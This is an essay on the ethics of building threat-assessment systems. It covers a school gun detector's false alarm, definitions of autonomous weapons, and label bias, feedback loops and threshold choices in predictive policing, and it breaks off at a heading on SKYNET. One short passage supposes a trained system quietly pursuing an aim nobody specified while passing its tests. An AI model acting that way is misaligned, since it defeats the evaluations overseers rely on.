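# The ethics of building autonomous threat-assessment systems: what their makers can foresee

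## What a threat-assessment system does and what its maker might foresee

A threat-assessment system is software that scores people or objects for danger so that a person or machine can act on the score. Police forces have used such systems to rank residents by their risk of violence. Schools use them to search camera footage for guns, and air-defence crews use them to tell an attacking aircraft from a harmless one. Some are attached to a weapon, while others only send a message. Their makers are the people who design, train or integrate them, as distinct from the operators who use them. Makers do most of their work before the system goes into use, and they will never meet most of the people it scores. The ethics of building such a system depends largely on whether they can foresee at that point whom it will rank as dangerous, and on what they owe those people if they cannot.

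### From a camera frame to a police search

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland, finished a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that week that the episode began with an alert from a gun detector. The detector, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, ran on the school district's ordinary security cameras. The steps that led from those cameras to the handcuffs are the same as in most threat-assessment systems.

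The system starts with data, in this case still frames from several thousand cameras. From each frame the software computes features, the measurable properties on which it can base a judgement, such as the outline of an object or its position in a hand. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the case. According to The Banner, it traced the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, near his hip, with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. The office concluded that the software had not reacted to a crisp bag as such. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds the object's reflective surface to these factors.

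The software then reduces the features to a score, and only a frame that scores above a threshold produces an alert. Allen and three other students, who sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, allege that the score in this case was a 90 percent probability that a firearm was present. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the frame, thought it closely resembled a gun and passed it on.

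According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a county police facilitator had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal had also received the alert but missed the cancellation. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23, nineteen minutes after the alert. By then, a probability about an object had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The district later stressed, in an email that The Banner quotes, that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals", which is accurate about the software but made no difference to Allen.

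### How much the machine leaves to a person

Omnilert's detector only sends alerts, and someone has to read the alert and pick up a phone before anything happens to anyone. Other systems act by themselves while a person watches and can stop them, and some act when nobody can intervene. Military writers call these three arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives a pistol as the simplest in-the-loop weapon, since it does nothing until someone pulls the trigger. Its example of an out-of-the-loop weapon is a sentry gun that fires at whatever moves in its sector.

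The boundaries between in, on and out of the loop are not sharp. The entry counts the sentry gun as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptor the same way for the same reason. How much control an off switch gives depends on how much time and information its holder has. The US Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and its definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes that definition as the exemplar of the standard view. Outlook India (2026) notes that the three loops are not agreed legal classes, and that the degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can step in before the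 weapon strikes.

People and software may have shared the choice of target in a recent strike. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Outlook India, human operators steered the drone to the gas station, and software on board then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic work on the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

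Most of this debate uses the definition given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or weight. It compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, so a landmine meets the definition.

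Lundgren and Wood object that a definition this wide puts landmines, missile interceptors and conceivably a propaganda chatbot under one heading. They would keep a tidied version as a base and add terms for each purpose. They have a point about drafting rules, and that drafting is now under way. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The wide definition is useful for the question of foresight because it isolates the one feature all these devices share, which the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

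The developers of a police risk list and of an air-defence radar both write a general description of danger in advance, which a machine then applies to particular people or objects they never had in mind. For the risk list, they decide which records count towards a resident's score and how heavily, and a resident who ranks near the top may get a police visit. For the radar, they decide what speed, course and radar return will mark an aircraft as hostile, which may lead to a strike.

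The two differ in other ways. The ICRC's paper leaves out computerised decision aids because a person still chooses whether to act on them, and an officer with a list has far more time to think than a crew facing an incoming missile. Those differences affect how bad an error will be and whether anyone can catch it, but not whether the maker could have known who would match.

### The kind, the rate and the instance

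"Could the maker have foreseen it?" has no single answer, because a person can foresee an error at three levels of detail.

A maker foresees the *kind* of error when she knows that errors of that kind will occur. A detector that looks for gun-like shapes will sometimes flag harmless things with that shape, and everyone involved at Kenwood knew this. The school system had warned people not to bring weapon lookalikes to campus. Omnilert employed staff to check its software's alerts, which suggests that it expected false positives (harmless people or things flagged as threats).

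A maker can foresee the *rate*, meaning how often it will happen, only if someone counts. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts sent to the schools called for notifying the police. If both figures describe the same stream, then of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four warranted a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students interpret this as a false-positive rate above 99 percent. Matthews points out that this isn't necessarily the false-positive rate, since some alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

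The weapon scanners at the doors of 27 Baltimore high schools, made by another company, Evolv, are a clearer example. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports 14,000 entries each morning and says about 30 percent set off an alert, nearly always because of a laptop, can or drink container. That is about 4,200 alerts a day. The scanners had found no weapons in the whole previous school year. Anyone with these figures can predict the next day's alerts fairly well.

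An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning, as The Banner reports it, that the software considers a moving object and takes no account of a person's race or gender. That reasoning concerns only what goes into the software, which could still make more errors with dark-skinned students or in the light of some schools' car parks. Only a count of errors by group would show whether it does.

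The *instance* is the particular case, here a certain boy with a certain bag at 7:04 on a Monday evening, which no one at Omnilert could have foreseen. Users of autonomous weapons always face this problem, since on the ICRC's account they cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike. The ICRC still requires commanders to make sure before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, and to allow for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes in circumstances between activation and strike. It adds that they can do this only under strict limits on the targets, the area and the duration. Such limits compensate for the lack of foresight, because where no civilians are present, nobody needs to predict which civilian will match the profile.

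It is disputed how useful it is to forecast a system's error rate. The ICRC says that users of complex swarms, groups of weapons whose joint behaviour nobody programmed directly, could predict that behaviour only as a spread of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons would probably be unlawful by nature. A good average is less of an excuse when the harm is graver and harder to reverse. A school scanner that flags laptops is a nuisance by comparison, and a known error rate may be all that anyone should ask for there.

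The same three levels apply to each part of a system: the definition of a threat, the threshold, the sensors and rules, the person who approves the alert, and any goals or values the software learns in training. What a maker can foresee may differ from part to part. A maker may know a sensor's error rate precisely but have no idea how often a tired principal will misread a text message. The claim "We could not have known it would be him" is nearly always true, but it settles the question only at the level of the instance.

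### Intending, foreseeing and failing to look

Foresight matters because blame depends partly on what was in a person's mind. Someone *intends* a harm when it is her goal or a means to her goal, so her plan fails if the harm does not occur. She merely *foresees* it when she expects it as a side effect that her plan does not need. Omnilert did not intend for police to search a boy with a bag of crisps. A company that sold a government a tool for identifying peaceful protesters to arrest would intend the arrests, even if it did not know the protesters' names.

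Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. Under the traditional view, the doctrine of double effect, a person with a good enough reason may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that she may never aim at. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that the harm is no less bad for the victim when it is a side effect. The laws of war follow the traditional view in forbidding all attacks aimed at civilians, but forbidding attacks expected to harm civilians incidentally only if that harm would be excessive. On either view, a maker is not excused just because she foresaw the harm without intending it. If she knows the rate, she knows that someone will be harmed, and she must justify going ahead by showing that the benefit is large enough, that a less harmful design would not achieve it, and that she has done what she can to limit the damage.

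A person who did not foresee a harm is at fault for her ignorance if a reasonably careful person in her position would have found out. The laws of war have a counterpart in the duty to take feasible precautions. Civil courts call this fault negligence, and it is one of the claims in the Kenwood lawsuit. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that school officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to humans for review. This defence can also count against the company. If false alarms are part of the design, then the company foresaw this kind of error, and the dispute is about whether the rest of the design dealt with such errors carefully enough.

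The inspector general found that a user who enlarges the image on a phone may overlook the message cancelling the alert, and that the principal had paused the video to enlarge it. Nobody intended this, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone predicted it. But a trial with a few principals using their own phones would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon. Charles County's schools, in the same state, also had a working alternative. They installed Omnilert in the same year but sent alerts only to their security team because, in its director's words, "Principals are not security experts". Failing to foresee the problem is a weak excuse when it was so easy to discover and an alert can bring armed police. It is harder to say how the blame divides between the company that designed the notification and the district that chose its recipients.

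Makers who say they did not foresee a harm have a stronger excuse the more it would have taken to discover it. Where no amount of care would have revealed the harm, some philosophers see a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

### Wrong scores and unwanted aims

People who worry about these systems often conflate the fear that a system will score people wrongly with the fear that it will come to pursue an aim of its own. Kenwood was entirely a case of the first. The detector worked as its makers had built it to, but it misclassified an image that also misled several people. A device can do harm without having an aim, as landmines have done in maiming civilians for generations.

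*Warfare* describes a machine in "a loop of its own", with something like moral agency, and says that no such machine exists yet. Even if that is true, the second fear remains, because a trained system's behaviour could consistently serve a goal that no maker specified without the system having free will or a conscience. It is useful to separate the two fears because they call for different evidence. Counting a system's mistakes against known outcomes will show whether it scores badly, but may not reveal an unintended aim that happens to produce the right answers throughout testing.

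Makers also have to consider dual use, which means that the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Warfare* observes that the computer vision a car uses to recognise pedestrians is very similar to the kind a weapon uses to find targets, so companies that improve one help to advance the other.

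## How a definition of threat becomes a ranking of people

No instrument can record violence that hasn't happened yet, so a maker who wants software to predict violence has to train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in that is already on file, such as arrests. The software then ranks people by the proxy, and how closely that ranking matches the real danger they pose depends on how the records were made.

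### Arrests in place of violence

To train such a model, the maker gathers old records of what was known about each person at some past date, such as age, earlier arrests and address. She gives each record a label, which is the outcome the model is to predict, such as whether police arrested the person for violence in the following year. An algorithm finds the weighting of the facts that best reproduces the labels, and the maker uses those weights to score and rank people today. If the label is arrest, the score is a forecast of arrest, even if the product's name includes the word "threat".

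Suppose Adam and Ben each have a 10 percent chance of committing a violent offence next year. Police make an arrest for one such offence in five in Adam's district and two in five in Ben's. Adam's chance of arrest is then 2 percent and Ben's is 4 percent. A model that fits the arrest data perfectly will give Adam a score of 2 and Ben a score of 4, although they are equally dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 people like Adam live in the first district and 1,000 like Ben in the second, and police have time to visit 1,000 people. The model picks everyone in Ben's district. Over the year, about 100 people in each district commit a violent offence, and police arrest about 40 people in Ben's district and 20 in Adam's. The maker's forecasts look excellent when she checks them against the arrests, but nothing in her data shows that the two groups were equally violent.

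Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call this mismatch label bias in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, and show that extra information can make it worse. Suppose Adam and Ben each have two past arrests. At the arrest rates above, Adam's arrests suggest about ten offences and Ben's about five. If each man's future offending falls halfway between his own past and an average of seven offences, Adam will commit about 8.5 offences and Ben about six, but police will arrest Adam 1.7 times on average and Ben 2.4 times. A model that includes the address correctly predicts more arrests for Ben, so anyone who reads its scores as a measure of danger will rank the two men in the wrong order. A model without the address gives them equal scores, which is a smaller error.

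Leaving neighbourhood out of a model trained on arrests will generally improve its predictions of violence if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, neighbourhood is positively correlated with arrests and negatively with violence, or the reverse. This result assumes that the model's forecast is linear in neighbourhood. The maker can calculate the correlation with arrests from her data, but she has to assume the one with violence, because nobody recorded the violence. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, they had real rearrests but had to simulate the offences, and whether to include location depended on how strongly they assumed it affected offending. More data cannot settle that question unless it includes some measure of offending that does not come from the police.

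Some labels are much better than others, however. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises the many risk tools that count any new arrest, including arrests for drug crimes, where enforcement is especially uneven. Arrests for violence may be less skewed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reviews earlier research in which white violent offenders were at least as likely as Black ones to be arrested, though it treats the question as open. Arrests for robbery are thus a more defensible label than arrests of any kind, and a maker can choose between them with very little effort.

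### Scores that produce their own evidence

A ranking can also change the records used to produce the next one. Police watch high-scoring places or people more closely, so they find and report more offences, and the new reports raise the scores. *To predict and serve?* (Kristian Lum and William Isaac, 2016) provided the first evidence of this feedback loop in policing software.

To measure drug crime without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac built a simulated population with the demographic make-up of Oakland, California, and used a national health survey from 2011 to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Police had made most of their drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, with about 200 times as many arrests there as in other parts of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran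 the Oakland police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold daily forecasts of where crime would occur. For 2011, the algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

The simulation tested for a feedback loop by adding 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and feeding the larger numbers back in. The algorithm's forecasts then concentrated more and more on the places it had already picked. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop can arise but not how fast it would develop in a real city.

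PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That limits what the Oakland result shows about the product as sold, but it also means the company knew about this kind of error. Another objection was that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

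*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why the loop runs away. Its model has one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it doesn't show that the areas are alike. When the crime rate is 10 percent in the first area and 11 percent in the second, the officer ends up patrolling only the second, although the first would get about 48 percent of his time if patrols were proportional to crime.

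The mistake is to count discovered crimes without adjusting for how often officers visit each area. If an officer spends nine days in ten in one of two identical areas, nine-tenths of the crimes he discovers will be there. Discarding 90 percent of the crimes he discovers in that area and 10 percent of those he discovers in the other makes the counts comparable. With this correction, both the urn model and a simulation of PredPol settled around the true crime rates that Ensign and colleagues had put in. The correction only filters the input data, so a police force could apply it without changing the vendor's code.

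Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If these reports carry half the weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 46 percent of patrols in the 10-and-11-percent example, which is close to the correct share. But the simulated PredPol stayed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. The calculation also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police.

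### Chicago's list

Unlike these studies, which rank places, Chicago's police ranked people. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the city's South Side, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and, according to Lum and Isaac, no recent contact with the police. He was on the Strategic Subject List, which became known as the "heat list".

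A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had designed the first version, which counted a person's links to homicide victims. A person had a direct link if police had once arrested them together with someone who later became a victim, and an indirect link if the connection ran through one other person. The model used these counts to estimate the chance that the person would become a homicide victim too. Homicide is a good label because police learn of a far larger share of killings than of drug deals. The inputs were more questionable, since only people who had been arrested could have a link.

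*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the list's first year. Police staff had adjusted the computer's selection and put 426 people on the list in March 2013. Over the following year, 405 people in Chicago died by homicide, three of whom were on the list. A listed person's risk was about 0.7 percent, or about 233 times that of a resident without a criminal record. The model had identified people in unusual danger, but homicide was rare even among them, and more than 99 percent of those listed were not killed that year.

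Saunders and colleagues compared the listed people with similar people who were not on the list. Being listed did not make anyone measurably less likely to be shot or killed, but it made them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group, and the groups were matched statistically rather than assigned at random. The police department explained that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. They were using a ranking of probable victims as a ranking of probable offenders, although the model had not changed. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on such implementation problems than on the idea of prediction, but the study does not settle the question.

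It is less clear whether the list also created a feedback loop. In this pilot, a high score brought more scrutiny, but the evidence that scrutiny led to more arrests is weak. Listed people were about 50 percent more likely than their matches to have an officer file a contact card on them in the following year. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, and the extra contact did not account for the shooting arrests.

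By July 2018 the list had grown to 399,412 people with scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model now predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, so the score did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders, who need quite different treatment. Anyone police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a driving violation. A gunshot victim whom police had never arrested received none, because the department had no identification number for them. The fifth version of the model also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the charge or a court acquitted the person.

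The department used the scores to help choose people for social services, but district commanders may also have used them to select people for tougher prosecution. One commander guessed that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, when 16.3 percent were listed in the data as confirmed members. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not raise a person's score and create a feedback loop, but staying out of trouble could not lower it either. The department closed the programme in November 2019.

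### Suspicion by design in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities appear to have chosen their proxies on purpose, whereas nobody in Chicago set out to rank people by how closely police had watched them. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data on residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Some of those people end up in detention or in political education camps. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse-engineered a copy of the officers' phone app between 2018 and 2019 and recovered many of the flagging criteria from its code.

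The app directs officers to note whether someone belongs to one of 36 "person types" or uses any of 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. It sends officers to ask why a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, why a phone has gone offline or why one person filled up another person's car. People can come under investigation because a relative has a new phone number. Officers may also log that someone avoids the front door or rarely socialises with the neighbours. When a checkpoint identifies a person of interest, the app lists three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them at once.

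Much of this works by simple conditional rules. For instance, the system opens an investigation if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, so it does not know how much that system also uses statistical prediction. The visible rules are enough to sort the population by suspicion, and the authorities restrict people's movement according to the level of threat they perceive.

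The Chinese government describes the programme as counter-terrorism and claims that it targets terrorists precisely. On that account, using WhatsApp would be an extremely poor proxy for planning an attack. Human Rights Watch doubts that catching terrorists is a central goal, since many of the criteria have no clear connection to violence. If the authorities instead want to find people who have foreign contacts or live outside their control, the criteria suit that purpose.

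Better data would have opposite effects in Chicago and Xinjiang. In Chicago, a model that distinguished convictions from dropped charges, as the inspector general recommended, would have treated people more fairly. In Xinjiang, a more accurate detector of WhatsApp users would help the police detain more people for lawful behaviour. Statistical tests for label bias compare a proxy with the outcome its users care about, so they cannot detect when that outcome is itself wrong, as it is in Xinjiang.

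A harm can fall between accident and purpose. The makers of Chicago's score did not want to punish people for charges that never led to a conviction, but they included arrests on such charges in the score. In the terms of the previous section, they could foresee that harm without intending it, and had to justify it.

### Whether people judge danger any better

Defenders of risk scores reply that police officers, judges and probation staff rank people anyway, using proxies such as a street's reputation or a suspect's manner, and seldom write those proxies down. Lum and Isaac partly agree, conceding that human analysts often worked from the same records and that their decisions were often discriminatory too.

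The evidence on accuracy favours the defenders. Saunders and colleagues describe statistical risk assessment as more reliable and valid than the subjective judgements it has largely replaced in courts and prisons, though its accuracy is only moderate. They also report a field trial in which police patrolled places picked either by PredPol or by crime analysts. PredPol forecast crime better than the analysts did, and the patrols it guided reduced crime more, but its developers co-wrote the study. In a second trial of a different forecasting programme, property crime fell no further than it did under ordinary hot-spot policing.

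The software and human analysts look more alike on racial fairness. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied data from Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or analysts chose the locations. This comparison also comes from people with an interest in the result, and even if it is accurate, it shows only that the software was no worse. If analysts and software draw on the same police records, they would probably share any skew in them.

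Another weakness of these comparisons is that they usually score both sides against recorded crime, which gives a model trained to predict police records an advantage over a human. The model in the example of Adam and Ben would beat any judge who correctly rated the two men as equal. To find out whether models or humans are better at predicting violence itself, a researcher needs a label that depends little on policing, such as homicides or a survey of victims.

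Makers who take the criticism seriously can also improve their proxies. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) describes a tool whose developers excluded all juvenile arrests and all predictors based on earlier arrests for less serious crimes. It also disputes the idea that heavy policing is simply imposed on poor areas, because emergency calls largely determine where big-city police go, and residents of disadvantaged areas call more often. That is a fair point about the cause of heavy policing, but it does not justify the score, because Ben is no more violent than Adam, even though Ben's neighbours may well have asked for the extra patrols.

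The claim about openness is partly right. The inspector general could list the inputs to Chicago's score, and Human Rights Watch could read a rule about electricity meters, whereas nobody can inspect an officer's hunch. But few users understood what the Chicago score meant, and Human Rights Watch had to obtain and reverse-engineer the app to learn what was in it. The defence also assumes that the software replaces a judgement a person would otherwise have made. Detectives would not have assessed 399,412 Chicagoans for their risk of a shooting, so without the software most of those people would have had no score instead of a crude one.

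### What these makers could have known

All of these makers could foresee the kind of error their systems would make. Criminologists have known since at least the nineteenth century that police files are an incomplete and unrepresentative record of crime, and PredPol's decision to leave out drug offences shows that people in the industry knew this too.

The rate was harder to know, but it could be estimated. For Oakland, two researchers did so with a public health survey and the police's own records. In Chicago, the developers could compare the list with each year's shootings, and for a later version they reported that 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Yet neither the police department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. When RAND's study of the first version came out, the department announced that it was already using the fifth.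 So little checking is hard to excuse in a programme with $3.8 million in federal grants. The builders of the Xinjiang app hardly needed a test to predict that it would flag people for using WhatsApp, since they had written that rule themselves.

A ranked list, unlike the gun detector at Kenwood, lets police see who has been flagged before they act. Omnilert could not know which student its software would flag until the alert went out, and police were on their way minutes later. The Illinois team worked with anonymised data, so it could see which records ranked highest but not whose they were. The police department then matched the scores to names. The department knew McDaniel's name before it sent anyone to his door and could have read his record first, even though it could not have predicted which three of the 426 would die.

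## How a threshold decides how many harmless people are flagged

A ranking like Chicago's doesn't determine how far down the list anyone should act, so someone has to choose a threshold. Even with a very accurate system, most of the people above the threshold may be harmless, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones in the population.

### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 100, or 0.01 percent, are threats. This share is called the base rate. At the chosen threshold, the system catches 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless people. It therefore flags 99 threats and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless people. Only about 9 percent of the people it flags are threats.

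Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form. If p is the base rate, t the share of threats caught and f the false positive rate (the share of harmless people flagged), then:

chance that a flagged person is a threat = (t × p) / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of the population that is both dangerous and flagged, and the bottom is the share that is flagged. Here that gives 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999), or about 0.09. Statisticians call this the system's precision.

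This system classifies 99.9 percent of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would do slightly better, at 99.99 percent. The base rate fallacy is confusing the share of harmless people who get flagged, 0.1 percent, with the share of flagged people who are harmless, 91 percent.

A flag is still strong evidence. The system is 990 times as likely to flag a given threat as a given harmless person, so a flag raises the probability that someone is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. The probability remains low because threats are so rare in this population. If an operator used the same system on 10,000 people of whom 100 were threats, it would flag 99 threats and about 10 harmless people, a precision of 91 percent. A maker who tests a detector on a group with many threats and sells it for use on the general public will therefore lead buyers to greatly overestimate how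 likely a flagged person is to be a threat, even if both error rates stay the same.

In *Entries Tagged "false positives"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considers a more extreme case, a system that searches for about ten terrorist plots a year. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless event in a million, the police would have 2,750 false alarms to investigate every day, which implies that the system screens about a trillion events a year. He adds that lowering the false positive rate that far would make the system miss some real plots.

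### What a threshold implies about costs

A low threshold catches more threats and flags more harmless people, while a high one does the reverse. To choose between them, a maker has to compare the harm of the two errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed threat), and q the probability that a particular person is a threat. Flagging this person has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, since it does harm only if he is harmless. Leaving him alone has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

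q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad missing a threat is relative to flagging a harmless person. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent.

Suppose a model sorts the same million people into four bands by their probability of being a threat.

| Probability of being a threat | People | Threats | Harmless |
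|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| about 0.001% | 998,550 | 10 | 998,540 |

With the 1 percent threshold, the system flags the top three bands, catching 90 threats and flagging 1,360 harmless people. With the 50 percent threshold and the same model and data, it flags only the top band, catching 30 threats and flagging 20 harmless people. Whoever sets the threshold makes a moral choice about whether to put 1,340 more harmless people under suspicion in order to catch 60 more threats. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 50 percent because that was the software's default has treated missing a threat and flagging a harmless person as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

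Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, a commentary by Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia, notes that vendors or agencies often set these thresholds quietly. It contrasts this with medicine, where the developers of a test for an infectious disease may openly accept more false positives to avoid missing contagious patients, and doctors then examine each case. Developers can use standard tools such as the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of threats caught against the share of harmless people flagged at every possible threshold. Lungu and Johnson point out that such tools show the available trade-offs but cannot determine how much error a society should tolerate.

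Every threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody wrote the ratio down, and anyone who knows the threshold can work it out. This is true even though some people will object that nobody can put a value on a death or on a child's terror at gunpoint. A better objection is that some treatment is wrong below a certain level of evidence, even if it would reduce total harm. The law works partly like this. Courts in civil cases generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which fits treating both errors as equally bad, but they demand far more evidence before they convict someone of a crime. If proof beyond reasonable doubt meant 95 percent certainty, which courts do not say, it would imply that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

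The harm done by a false positive also depends on what happens after the alert. A threshold of 1 percent may be sensible if a guard will glance at a picture, but indefensible if armed officers will arrive. So a maker cannot set a threshold responsibly without knowing what the customer will do with the alerts. Letting the customer set it may be fair, provided the customer sees how many harmless people each setting will flag.

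The formula also needs q to be a real probability. A detector's score is one only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 images with a score of 90 percent contain a gun. If a maker trains a detector on equal numbers of images with and without guns, a score of 90 percent means that, among those images, an image is nine times as likely to contain a gun as not. On a camera where one image in 10,000 contains a gun, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.09 percent. How Omnilert calculates its scores is not public, so the 90 percent that the Kenwood students allege may not be a real probability.

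### When equal precision means unequal false alarms

A single threshold can also treat groups differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The score's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both claims could be true. She used an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

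false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

As before, p is the base rate, and the miss rate is the share of threats the system fails to flag. The identity follows from counting. Among N people, the system flags N × p × (1 − miss rate) real threats. Multiplying that number by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) harmless people gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

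In a hypothetical example, a system screens two groups of 1,000 people. The first contains 100 threats and the second 200. In each group, the system misses 20 percent of the threats, and half of the people it flags are threats. In the first group it flags 80 threats and 80 harmless people, so its false positive rate is 80 out of 900, or 8.9 percent. In the second it flags 160 of each, so the rate is 160 out of 800, or 20 percent. A harmless person in the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the first.

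The maker could lower the second group's false positive rate to 8.9 percent, but if she kept the precision at 50 percent, the system could catch only about 71 of that group's 200 threats. If she had a better model for that group and kept catching 160, about 69 percent of the people flagged there would be threats, compared with 50 percent in the first group, so an alert would be stronger evidence of a threat in the second group than in the first.

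Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores without a threshold in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for harmless people in both groups, and the same average score for dangerous people in both groups. No score can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

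People disagree about which measure should take priority. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that it is often better to treat equally risky people alike. This supports one threshold for everyone, since the harm from an error does not obviously depend on a person's group. But harmless people in the second group face more suspicion because of what other members of their group do, and they may reasonably object that this is not their fault. A single threshold seems to me too quick an answer where a false alarm does more harm in one group than in another, for instance because its members have more to fear from an encounter with armed police.

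None of this helps a maker whose base rates are wrong. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, as in the example of Adam and Ben, part of the difference between the groups' recorded rates comes from policing rather than from how dangerous their members are.

### The NSA's SKYNET slides

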